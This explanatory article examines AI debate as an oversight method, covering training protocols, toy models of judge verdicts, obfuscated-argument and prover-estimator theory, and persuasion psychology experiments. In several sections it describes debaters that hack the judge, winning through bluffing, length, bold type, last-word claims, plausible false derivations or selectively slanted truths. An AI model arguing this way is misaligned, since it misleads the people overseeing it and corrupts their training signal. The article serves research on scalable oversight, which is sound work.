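# Does training AI debaters to persuade a judge reward better arguments or superficial cues?

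## How debate training works, and what counts as a good argument

AI debate is a training method in which two AI models argue before a judge, whose verdict decides how much reward each model receives. The judge can be a person or another language model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more or reason better than they do.

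In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number assigned to a model's output, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. On some tasks a simple program can assign the reward by comparing a final answer in mathematics with an answer key or by running tests on a piece of code. On others a person can judge the result, even if they could not produce it themselves. For example, someone who cannot make a simulated robot do a backflip can still see whether it has done one. But a person reading a long proof may miss the one flaw that ruins it, which would make their approval a poor training signal. For such harder cases, Irving and colleagues proposed having a second model, as able as the first, look for the flaw and explain it. In their small example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The Alaska debater objects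 that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only this last point and does not need to survey every destination.

Much of what developers want from a model can't be checked against a known correct answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about experiments at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the example of code that programmers can maintain, not just code that passes its tests. A single attempt at a long task can also run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far too much for a person to grade quickly. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to grade the next ones.

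The reward depends only on who convinces the judge, so a debater gets the same reward whether it wins with a better argument or by writing more, sounding more confident or citing an authority. Irving and colleagues discuss this risk under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" and saw no easy fix. For example, if both debaters got a bonus for honesty, they could agree on a consistent set of lies.

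### One step of training

The paper behind the DeepMind post, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) and with the same title, describes the procedure closely enough to follow a single step. Their questions resembled competition mathematics; an easier one will do for illustration. A shop raises the price of an 80-euro coat by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. What does the coat cost now? (The answer is 75 euros.)

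The model first plays the proposer. It reasons in private, then writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer, such as 80. The same model, with a different prompt, then plays the critic. It reads the question and the visible solution and writes a critique of at most 150 words. A weaker model, the judge, reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. Because a single verdict may be due to chance, the researchers average eight verdicts. If the judge accepts the answer in six of the eight, the proposer's reward r is 0.75 and the critic's is 1 − r, or 0.25.

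The algorithm then updates the model by holding the earlier turns fixed, sampling several alternative texts for one turn, and shifting the model's weights towards the texts that earned more reward. About half of each batch trains the proposer's role and half the critic's, and the two roles share one set of weights. The judge does not change. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key, but they used it only to measure the effects of training, not to calculate the updates.

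In this example, the judge has given the proposer a reward of 0.75 for a wrong answer. Suppose also that one of several critiques of the same solution puts its main claim in bold type and wins two more votes than the rest. The update makes bold type more likely, whether or not that critique was better argued.

### Variants of the protocol

The coat example is a *proposer-critic debate*, in which one model can propose any answer and another must criticise it. In the 2018 proposal, both debaters chose their own answers, which could be the same, and Irving and colleagues stressed that "No one is forced to lie".

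In an *assigned-position debate*, researchers tell each debater which answer to defend, and one of the answers is false. In an example from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the question was why the family in a short story was travelling together. One debater had to argue that they were missionaries who wanted to colonise new planets, and the other that they hoped to make money. Only the debaters could read the story; the judge saw the passages they chose to quote. Irving and colleagues had already given the reason for assigning sides in experiments. If an honest debater beats any liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and a debater free to choose its side should learn it.

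Arnesen and colleagues also computed the reward differently. Their judge gave a degree of confidence instead of a verdict, and they trained on pairs of speeches for the same side. If r₀ and r₁ are the judge's expected confidence in that side after each speech, they trained the model to prefer speech 0 to speech 1 with probability σ(γr₀ − γr₁), where γ is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This target probability is one half when the speeches are equally convincing, and moves towards 0 or 1 as the gap between them widens.

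In *consultancy*, a single model argues for an answer without an opponent, though in some versions the judge may ask questions. The story debate would become a consultancy if only the debater who argues for money took part. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits the set-up to Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023, and likens it to a person's everyday decision about whether to accept one model's answer. Experimenters usually give the consultant the false answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe this as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They also ran an "open" version in which the consultant picks its own side.

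*RLAIF*, short for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which a language model's judgement is the reward. For example, one model writes a summary of a report, a second model scores it, and the score is used directly to update the first model. By this definition, debate before a model judge is also RLAIF. But when researchers compare the two, they use "RLAIF" to mean the version without a critic, which is similar to open consultancy in which the judge asks no questions.

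*Best-of-N selection* imitates some of the effect of training without changing any weights. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a debater write 16 candidate arguments and kept the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most persuasive. Even modest selection has a marked effect, since drawing ten texts at random, with replacement, from a pool of 50 raises the chance of including the judge's favourite from 2% for a single draw to about 18% (1 − (49/50)¹⁰). Arcadia Alignment, a research group that used such pools to study debate in 2026, warns that the method cannot show what a model learns across questions, such as a trick that fools the judge on all of them.

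### Three things people call argument quality

People call an argument good because its conclusion is true, because its reasons support the conclusion, or because it persuades an audience. An argument can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. "Seventeen is prime because it is odd" has a true conclusion, but the reason doesn't support it, since nine is odd and not prime. A traveller who infers from the printed timetable that the train leaves at noon has good support for that conclusion, but is wrong if the railway changed the times yesterday. Either argument might persuade a listener.

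Argumentation researchers have exact terms for the second and third meanings. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reproduces definitions in which an argument is *cogent* if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it, and argumentation is *effective* if it persuades its target audience. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) lists a further dimension, *reasonableness*, which is how much an argument helps resolve a disagreement and depends partly on what the audience accepts. For debate training, the useful sense of argument quality is close to cogency, meaning how well the content supports the conclusion rather than how many people it convinces.

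The difference can be subtle. In the story debate, the debater for the missionaries quoted a family member's hope of building up a "good-sized community" by having many children. The quotation was genuine, so the premise was acceptable, but it was weak evidence of a religious mission. The opponent objected that the story mentioned no religious motive. A judge who checked only whether the words appeared in the story would have overrated the argument.

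Psychologists have run into the same difficulty. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, known for their influential account of persuasion, defined a strong message as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts in people told to think about it. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) relays the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's objection that, on this definition, finding that strong arguments persuade careful readers is like finding that bachelors are unmarried. The paper then checks how much this circularity mattered. Two assessors went through 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments for a compulsory university exam, using an independent list of questions about whether the evidence made each claim probable and whether the promised benefit was desirable. About 3% of the answers counted against the "strong" arguments and 25% against the "weak" ones, so in that material the convincing arguments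 were also better supported. But Petty and Cacioppo wrote those arguments by hand, and the match may not hold for arguments produced by a training algorithm that searches for whatever convinces.

Khan and colleagues' measure of persuasiveness has a similar limit. They call one debater more persuasive than another if it wins more than half of their matches, averaged over both ways of assigning the answers to the debaters. The measure is appealing because it needs no answer key, but it doesn't show why the judge chose one debater over the other.

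### Peripheral cues and elaboration

A *peripheral cue* is a feature, such as length, confidence, claimed authority or fluency, that can sway a verdict without the judge assessing the argument's content. *Elaboration* is how much a judge thinks about the content before deciding, or in Petty and Cacioppo's words, "the extent to which a person scrutinizes the issue-relevant arguments" (quoted in TheorizeIt's *Elaboration likelihood model*). Their theory holds that the more people elaborate, the more they rely on arguments rather than cues.

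In the coat example, the proposer answers 80 euros, reasoning that a rise and a cut of the same percentage cancel out. One critic replies, "The cut applies to 100 euros, not 80. A quarter of 100 is 25, so the coat costs 75." Another replies, "As any trained mathematician will confirm, this solution contains a CATASTROPHIC error. The cut applies to 100 euros, not 80, so the coat costs 75. No competent judge could accept the proposer's answer." The second critique is longer but gives no additional reason.

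The superficial cues are the parts of a criticism that the critic could write even if the answer were correct. If the proposer had correctly answered 75, the second critic could still have written its first and last sentences word for word, but its arithmetic would no longer have supported the criticism. A judge can reach the right verdict in every one of these cases by doing the sum, but has only the tone to go on without it.

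Good arguments and superficial cues are not always easy to separate. A critique may be long because it explains more. In the 2026 DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues capped the length of critiques to stop the critic from winning by verbosity, but they acknowledge that the cap also removes explanations the judge could have used. An expert's opinion can also be evidence if the judge can confirm that the expert holds it and has reason to trust the expert.

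### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

*Judge accuracy* is how often the judge's verdict matches the truth. *Proposer accuracy* is how often the proposer's own answer is correct, whatever the judge decides. The two need not rise and fall together, as some invented figures show.

| Out of 100 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer answers correctly | 60 | 80 |
| Judge accepts a correct answer | 54 of 60 | 40 of 80 |
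| Judge rejects a wrong answer | 36 of 40 | 18 of 20 |
| Judge accuracy | 90% | 58% |

Here the critic has learned to bluff, and the judge rejects half of the correct answers. The proposer still improves, because correct answers win half the time and wrong ones win only a tenth of the time. Arcadia Alignment argues more generally that the judge's signal only needs to be informative on average. The reverse can also happen, when a proposer gets fewer questions right but makes cruder mistakes that are easier for the judge to catch.

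The critic in this example is *judge hacking*, which means winning more verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Proposers can do it too. In the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues track it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score from −1 to 1 that combines the judge's correct and mistaken acceptances and rejections. The score is less sensitive than plain accuracy to the mix of right and wrong answers. They treat a drop in the score during training as a sign of hacking. With the invented figures in this example, it drops from 0.79 to 0.32.

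High judge accuracy can be just as misleading. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. This judge would be highly accurate because current models are usually right (one chose the correct side over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics), but a lie would be rewarded as much as the truth. They propose measuring the difference between the two rewards, log p(true) − log p(false), where p(true) is the judge's probability for the true answer when a model argues for it, and p(false) is the judge's probability for the false answer when a model argues for that. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a difference of about 0.29, while OpenTrust gives zero.

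Which accuracy matters, the debaters' or the judge's, depends on what developers deploy. Irving and colleagues noted that after training, the debaters can state their answers and stop. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first response and discard the critic, which they compare to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts. On this view, even a lying critic is tolerable during training as long as the proposer's answers improve. But if the critic wins every time, right and wrong answers both earn zero reward, and the proposer has nothing to learn from. If a person will read the debate to make a decision, judge accuracy is what matters.

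## What theory predicts when the verdict is the only reward

Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on the premise that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a liar will usually lose to an equally able opponent, and a reward that depends only on the verdict will push both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They considered it an empirical question whether the premise holds in any particular setting.

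### What the premise asks of the judge

Their clearest example is counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below one million, and the judge has no time to count them. Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, identifies that half. Alice then splits it the same way, Bob again identifies a half with a wrong figure, and after about 20 splits they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that number and do some addition and subtraction.

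Irving and colleagues also proved more generally that, with perfect play, a judge who can do only quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But perfect play requires debaters with unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob has to know which half contains the error.

The proof also needs a judge who gets the last small step right, and people may not. They are prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They would also have to rule against a debater who loses a single point, even if another of that debater's points was more moving. Otherwise, the debate would have to cover every point and would no longer be short. Irving and colleagues expected debate to work above some threshold of judging ability, but did not know whether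 people are above it.

Their small experiment with handwritten digits showed that the rules also matter. Two programs saw a whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a classifier acting as the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and neither could misreport a pixel. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but the honest program won 88.9% of the debates in which the two programs chose the six pixels. The successful lies clustered on 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink on them. The honest program therefore could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

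The truth may also have an advantage because more evidence supports it. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether raising the minimum wage tends to help or harm productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. Two rival economists do, and each submits four examples, which the politician checks. Since both can find four, the examples alone don't show which side has more. Suppose, however, that the politician announces in advance a random ranking of all possible sets of four and promises to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. One economist has 35,960 sets to choose from and the other has 70, so the economist with less evidence wins only about 0.2% of the time. Even an irrelevant preference, such as one for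 countries with seven-letter names, gives some advantage to the side with more examples. The method works because the politician verifies every example and sticks to the announced rule, so a persuasive tone can't affect the verdict.

### A toy model of the verdict

Most judges don't follow a rule as strict as the politician's, and may respond to length or confidence as well as content. A toy model with invented numbers shows how this changes the incentives. Let dQ be a debater's lead over its opponent in apparent argument quality, and dC its lead in peripheral cues. The judge gives these leads the weights a and b, and the debater's chance of winning is

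P(win) = σ(a·dQ + b·dC),

where σ is the logistic function. The table follows an honest debater whose arguments are better by one unit.

| Situation | a | b | dQ | dC | Honest debater wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither debater uses cues | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Only the opponent uses cues | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 38% |
| Both use cues equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Only the opponent uses cues, but the judge attends more to content | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | −1.5 | 82% |

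Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether thinking harder really shifts people's weights in this way.

The model also predicts what a debater will learn. A small improvement in quality raises the chance of winning by a·P(1 − P) per unit, and a small increase in cues raises it by b·P(1 − P) per unit. The factor P(1 − P) is the same in both, so training favours whichever feature has the larger weight relative to how hard it is for training to produce. That difficulty depends on how often the feature turns up among the sampled texts. Bold type turns up often, while a new and correct objection may be rare. Suppose that a unit of quality is four times as hard to produce as a unit of cues. With a judge for whom a = b = 1, effort put into cues then produces four times as many extra wins as the same effort put into quality. With the more careful judge, effort put into quality produces more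 extra wins, by a ratio of 0.5 to 0.3. A judge's attention therefore affects the current verdict and can also change what the debater learns to do next.

In consultancy, there is no opponent to offset the cues. If the judge accepts an answer with probability σ(aQ + bC), a wrong answer with Q = −1 has a 27% chance of being accepted without cues and a 62% chance with 1.5 units of them (again with a = b = 1). In debate, an opponent trained in the same way can learn the same cues, and the verdict depends only on the difference between the two debaters. A debater who gave up the cues alone would fall from a 73% chance of winning to 38%, so both keep using them, and the judge has to read through cues that cancel out.

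The cancelling works only if both sides have the same opportunities. A debater who speaks last can make a confident claim that nobody has a chance to answer, which has also been a problem in training language-model debaters. If the last word is worth 1.5 units, the honest debater wins 38% of debates when the opponent speaks last and 92% when it speaks last itself, an average of 65%. Swapping the order recovers much of the loss, but this isn't possible with a proposer and a critic, because the critic always speaks second. If the critic has this advantage, a correct proposer wins 38% of the time and a wrong one 8%. Being right still helps the proposer, but by 30 percentage points instead of 46.

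Irving and colleagues foresaw that speaking order could favor one debater. They suggested that debaters could speak simultaneously, that the judge could compare two debates with the order reversed, or that the judge could award compensating points, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5. Their digit experiment suggests another remedy, which is to make debaters commit to an answer at the start. When the liar could keep changing its claimed digit, the honest program won 81.5% of six-pixel debates if it moved second and 67.4% if it moved first, a gap of 14 points. The gap fell to 3 points when the liar had to name its digit at the start.

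Rewarding only wins also encourages gambling. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player who is behind and starts a risky fight, because a big loss is no worse than a small one. In the toy model, a debater whose total score is −2 wins 12% of the time. Suppose a wild accusation moves the score to −0.5 or −4.5 with equal probability. The average score falls to −2.5, but the chance of winning rises to 19%. They suggest that judges give graded scores instead, so that debaters no longer gain from gambles that lower their average score.

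### Sound-looking falsehoods and distracted judges

Q in the toy model is only apparent quality. Suppose a liar invents a derivation that looks sound, turning the honest debater's lead of 1 into a deficit of 1. The honest debater then wins 27% of the time with a = 1, and only 12% with a = 2. Giving more weight to content that the judge cannot check makes the verdict worse. How often this happens depends on the subject. *AI safety via debate* dealt with cases in which a disagreement narrows to something checkable, but *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a compelling lie may beat the correct answer on questions such as where to have dinner or which of two immigration policies is better for society.

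The model also adds cues and quality as separate terms, but too many cues may leave the judge with less attention for the arguments. If both debaters write at great length and this lowers a from 2 to 0.5, the honest debater's chance of winning drops from 88% to 62%, even though the two debaters' cues cancel exactly.

Even when the verdict is correct, a debater has some freedom in what it says. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different sets of true statements can win the same debate. A debater arguing that a drug works could cite only sound studies and still choose the ones that favour a particular manufacturer. In the protocol they analyse, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the judge overrules a report only if its error exceeds a set tolerance. The debater can therefore shade every report slightly and still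 win, and the hidden information it conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This kind of slanting isn't judge hacking, since the verdict is still correct, but a reward for winning does nothing to discourage it. The paper's partial remedy is to check for errors that persist across several rounds.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A falsehood that looks sound matters more because the opponent can't always expose it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described one such case from their debates between people, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The liar breaks a question into many parts, with an error somewhere among them that neither debater can locate.

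*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two primes. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one assertion is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number. If he picks a range, Alice divides it into ten more. If only one range at each level contains a factor, Bob will guess correctly three times in a row in about one in 1,000 debates. In the rest, the judge sees him challenge a true statement and lose.

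The prime-counting example depended on unlimited computing power at this point. Alice could build her argument without knowing where the flaw was, so lying was easier than refuting the lie. A more careful judge would not have helped, because the judge made no mistake. An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoids the problem by making debaters write out the complete argument, but that gives up the short debates that made the idea attractive.

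### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change Bob's task. Alice, now called the *prover*, still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the *estimator*, only gives a probability for each one and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. Her reward is proportional to his error, positive if she has the direction right and negative if she has it wrong. In the early rounds, the protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its subclaims imply. The debate continues with the chosen subclaim, and a person judges the last one.

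In the factoring example, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without it, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error is at most about 0.01. So she gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

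By their theorem, an honest prover can guarantee itself a minimum average reward whatever the estimator does, provided it can answer all of its own subclaims and its argument is stable. For any prover, there is also an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward below an amount proportional to how often its original answer is correct, plus a small margin. This upper bound ties the reward to the prover's accuracy, even on questions the judge could never answer alone.

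*Stability* means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. Support falls to half only if a quarter of the supportive studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps to be right has a ρ of 100, because a single error, which could be at any step, would ruin it.

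The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. For example, a prover could not win by arguing that a number is prime because none of ten ranges contains a factor, even if the number is prime. It would need a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe way to fail, and think it reasonable to distrust a conclusion that depends on many imprecise human judgements all being exactly right. But the protocol also excludes long chains of deduction, for which they suggest machine-checked proofs. The current version of their paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in an earlier preprint's definition of stability.

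*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol. Bob first checks whether Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if it is, she loses. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers support a view, when at most half do. She has then misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob can pick at random from her two thirds and find a misreported one at least a quarter of the time, without knowing in advance which they are. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single error would reverse the majority, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

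Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The original guarantee held only on average over questions, and the estimator's winning strategy depended on what the prover did. However, the new protocol may need many repetitions. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, it catches a liar in at least one debate in 64, so a liar might still win the other 63. That is far better than searching all 970,299 branches of an argument with 99 subclaims at each level, but the difference in reward between honesty and lying could be small in any one debate. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and reading the answers.

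Both protocols still assume that the human answers they rely on are right. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving writes this assumption as "M(H) is safe", where H is the people who answer the questions and M is the procedure that combines their answers. Asking more people can average out random mistakes, but if people consistently fall for the same confident phrasing, M needs another safeguard.

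### Whether debaters can learn to play well

These theorems describe debaters who already play well, and training has to produce such debaters. Irving and colleagues worried that training could cycle. Two debaters might both become honest, gradually forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the next one that starts lying. Keeping older versions as opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by constructing one, but each step of the construction uses the true answers, so nobody could carry it out in practice. Their bound on the estimator's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a step. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten.

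Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried ordinary training instead. They gave both roles to copies of a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and had them debate answers to questions about long passages. Larger models checked the final subclaims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every round of training to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). They trained the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth round.

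Neither the prover nor the estimator improved much in up to 100 rounds. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without a clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days to train. In a transcript from the three-billion version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

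Guan and Hou conclude that several of the theory's assumptions failed at once. The estimator's probabilities were unreliable, the arguments weren't stable, the prover did not adapt to its opponent, and the final checks were noisy. They call the mismatch between incentives and training structural rather than a matter of scale, but their evidence is weak. They also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. Their abstract describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that hardly changed and rarely earned a positive reward. The experiment is better evidence that small models could not learn the game than that the game rewards the wrong thing, and Guan and Hou say that it does not refute the theory.

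Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study the learning problem mathematically. Earlier proofs assume the debaters know how the judge will react to every argument, but here the debaters must learn this from one verdict at a time, without ever seeing the true answers. The results concern how often the proposer's answer is wrong.

One of their examples repeats a single yes-or-no question. The proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments, and the critic replies with an answer. If the proposer uses the decisive argument, the judge gives the true answer whatever the critic replies. If it uses the other, the judge adopts the critic's answer. At first neither debater knows which argument is which. Suppose the critic aims to minimise its losses in the worst case, which is that the proposer is right and uses the decisive argument every time.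 The critic then loses every round whatever it does, so by this standard all strategies are equally good, including always agreeing with the proposer. If the critic always agrees, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument keeps winning and never has a reason to change. This happens a quarter of the time, so the proposer makes at least 250 mistakes on average in 1,000 rounds.

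The remedy is to measure the critic's *regret*, which counts only the losses that a better reply could have avoided. A critic that minimises regret always contradicts the proposer, who then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. The failure may be less likely in practice than it sounds, because a training algorithm that samples several critiques and reinforces the winners would soon favour contradicting the proposer, which wins more often than agreeing. Still, the example shows that "each side tries to win" is not a precise enough goal to guarantee learning.

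In another example from Lechner and colleagues, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even when both minimise regret, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that cooperative training deserves more attention, but their cooperating debaters already share the goal of finding the true answer, a goal that debate training is supposed to instil.

Their last results concern a judge who is sometimes wrong. Suppose the best cooperating debaters would make d mistakes in the worst case with a perfect judge. If k of the verdicts are wrong, then on some problems the number of mistakes grows in proportion to k times d. Someone learning from ordinary labelled examples does much better, since their error rate eventually settles near the share of wrong labels. In one debate example, a perfect judge keeps the expected number of mistakes below nine however long the training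 lasts, but 100 wrong verdicts lead to at least 150. The wrong verdicts in that example are random, and the debaters are trying to find the truth. The bounds do not cover debaters who only want to win, who would have a reason to look for the judge's errors.

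## Laboratory experiments on how people are persuaded

Long before anyone proposed AI debate, psychologists were documenting that people often judge a message by who is speaking, or by how long and how confidently they speak, instead of by its argument. In terms of the toy model, psychologists have tried to find out what raises the weight a that people give to content and what lowers the weight b that they give to peripheral cues. Most of their experiments use one message and no opponent, which makes them closer to consultancy than to debate. They also tend to measure opinions about a policy or a product, which can't be scored as right or wrong.

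### Two models of careful and casual thinking

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) places persuasion on a continuum between two routes. On the *central route*, people form an opinion by testing each argument against what they already know. On the *peripheral route*, they adopt an opinion because of a simple cue, such as an expert's endorsement. Where someone falls on the continuum depends on motivation (for example, whether the outcome affects them) and ability (knowledge, time and freedom from distraction), and careful thought needs both. A person who badly wants to be right but doesn't know the subject may therefore have to rely on cues, and a conscientious judge of a debate between experts could easily be in this position.

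Petty and Cacioppo compare the two routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and works out each answer, while the other relies on rules of thumb, such as that option "a" is rarely correct. The first student may still get answers wrong, but is more likely to be right. Petty and Cacioppo also predict that opinions formed through the central route last longer and better resist counterarguments. If so, a judge persuaded by a cue should be easier for the next speaker to win back than a judge persuaded by an argument.

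The same feature can be an argument for one person and a cue for another. Petty and Cacioppo describe an experiment by Mark Snyder and Kenneth DeBono in which people who cared about the impression they made would pay more for a coffee when its slogan promised a cosy evening, while others would pay more when the slogan named the flavours. Petty and Cacioppo say both groups followed the central route, because each evaluated what it considered important. They define an argument as any information that helps a person judge the merits of something as that person sees them.

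The other main theory is the *heuristic-systematic model*, which Shelly Chaiken began to develop around the same time. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, explain that people learn rules such as "experts know best" and "argument length equals argument strength" from experience, and apply them with little effort. They think harder only if these rules leave them less confident than they want to be. Suppose a judge wants to be 80% sure of a verdict. If a debater's credentials already make the judge 80% sure, the judge has no reason to think further. If the credentials make the judge only 60% sure, the judge will study the arguments, given enough time and knowledge. On this account, a strong cue can both suggest a verdict and remove the judge's motive to check it.

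Petty and Cacioppo describe the two routes in their elaboration likelihood model as the extremes of a continuum, so Chaiken and Ledgerwood go too far in saying that the model treats them as mutually exclusive. O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, identifies a narrower disagreement. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, cues matter less as people think more, whereas in Chaiken's, cues and careful thought can operate together, so a cue may add to the effect of the arguments or change how a person interprets them. Chaiken's model also allows for people who think hard with a goal other than accuracy, such as defending their existing opinion or getting along with someone. Petty and Cacioppo allow for biased thinking too, for example when parents decide whether their children are delinquents.

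Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division into two routes. They argue that cues and arguments are both evidence from which people draw conclusions, and that cues seemed to work best on casual readers only because experimenters kept the cues short and made the arguments long. When they gave readers long, complicated information about a speaker's expertise, it influenced the more involved readers more. If they are right, a good argument could persuade a casual judge as long as it is short and easy to follow. This would favour debate, which aims to reduce a large dispute to one small point.

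### Personal relevance

Chaiken (1980) ran the first experiments on the heuristic-systematic model. In one, students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or disparaged undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a policy such as changing from semesters to trimesters. Students who expected to discuss the policy later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likeability made no difference to them. Students who expected to discuss a different topic were more persuaded by the likeable administrator, regardless of the number of arguments.

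Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, pointed out a flaw in this design. Listeners can notice that there are six arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number may itself have been a cue. They therefore kept the number of arguments constant and varied their quality.

Their 145 students at the University of Missouri believed they were rating the sound quality of recordings for a campus radio station. Each heard the same speaker propose that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers varied three things:

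- **Relevance.** Half the students read that the changes would begin the next year, and half that they would begin in ten years.
- **Source.** The recording supposedly came either from a class at a local high school or from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor.
- **Arguments.** The strong version gave statistics and other data, such as a claim that these exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author who took the exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions had eight arguments and were equally long.

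This gave eight groups of about 18 students. The table shows each group's average agreement with the proposal in standardised units, where zero is close to the overall average.

| Recording | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, Carnegie Commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
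| Weak arguments, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam was a year away, strong arguments raised agreement by about 1.1 units on average and the expert source raised it by only 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, the arguments raised agreement by 0.3 and the source by 0.7. The weights students gave to the arguments and the source therefore shifted as the toy model assumes, although the students heard almost the same recordings.

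The evidence that involved listeners gave more weight to content is stronger than the evidence that they gave less weight to the source. An F value compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and in this experiment it has to reach about 3.91 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The interaction between relevance and argument quality had an F value of 6.05, while the interaction between relevance and expertise had an F value of 3.92, just above that threshold.

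Students who expected to take the exam did not remember more of the arguments than the others, so Petty and colleagues concluded that persuasion depended on how students evaluated the arguments. Students also rated the speaker's qualifications higher after strong arguments (7.6 on an 11-point scale) than after weak ones (4.9). The stated source made a smaller difference to this rating, which was 6.8 for the Carnegie Commission and 5.7 for the school class.

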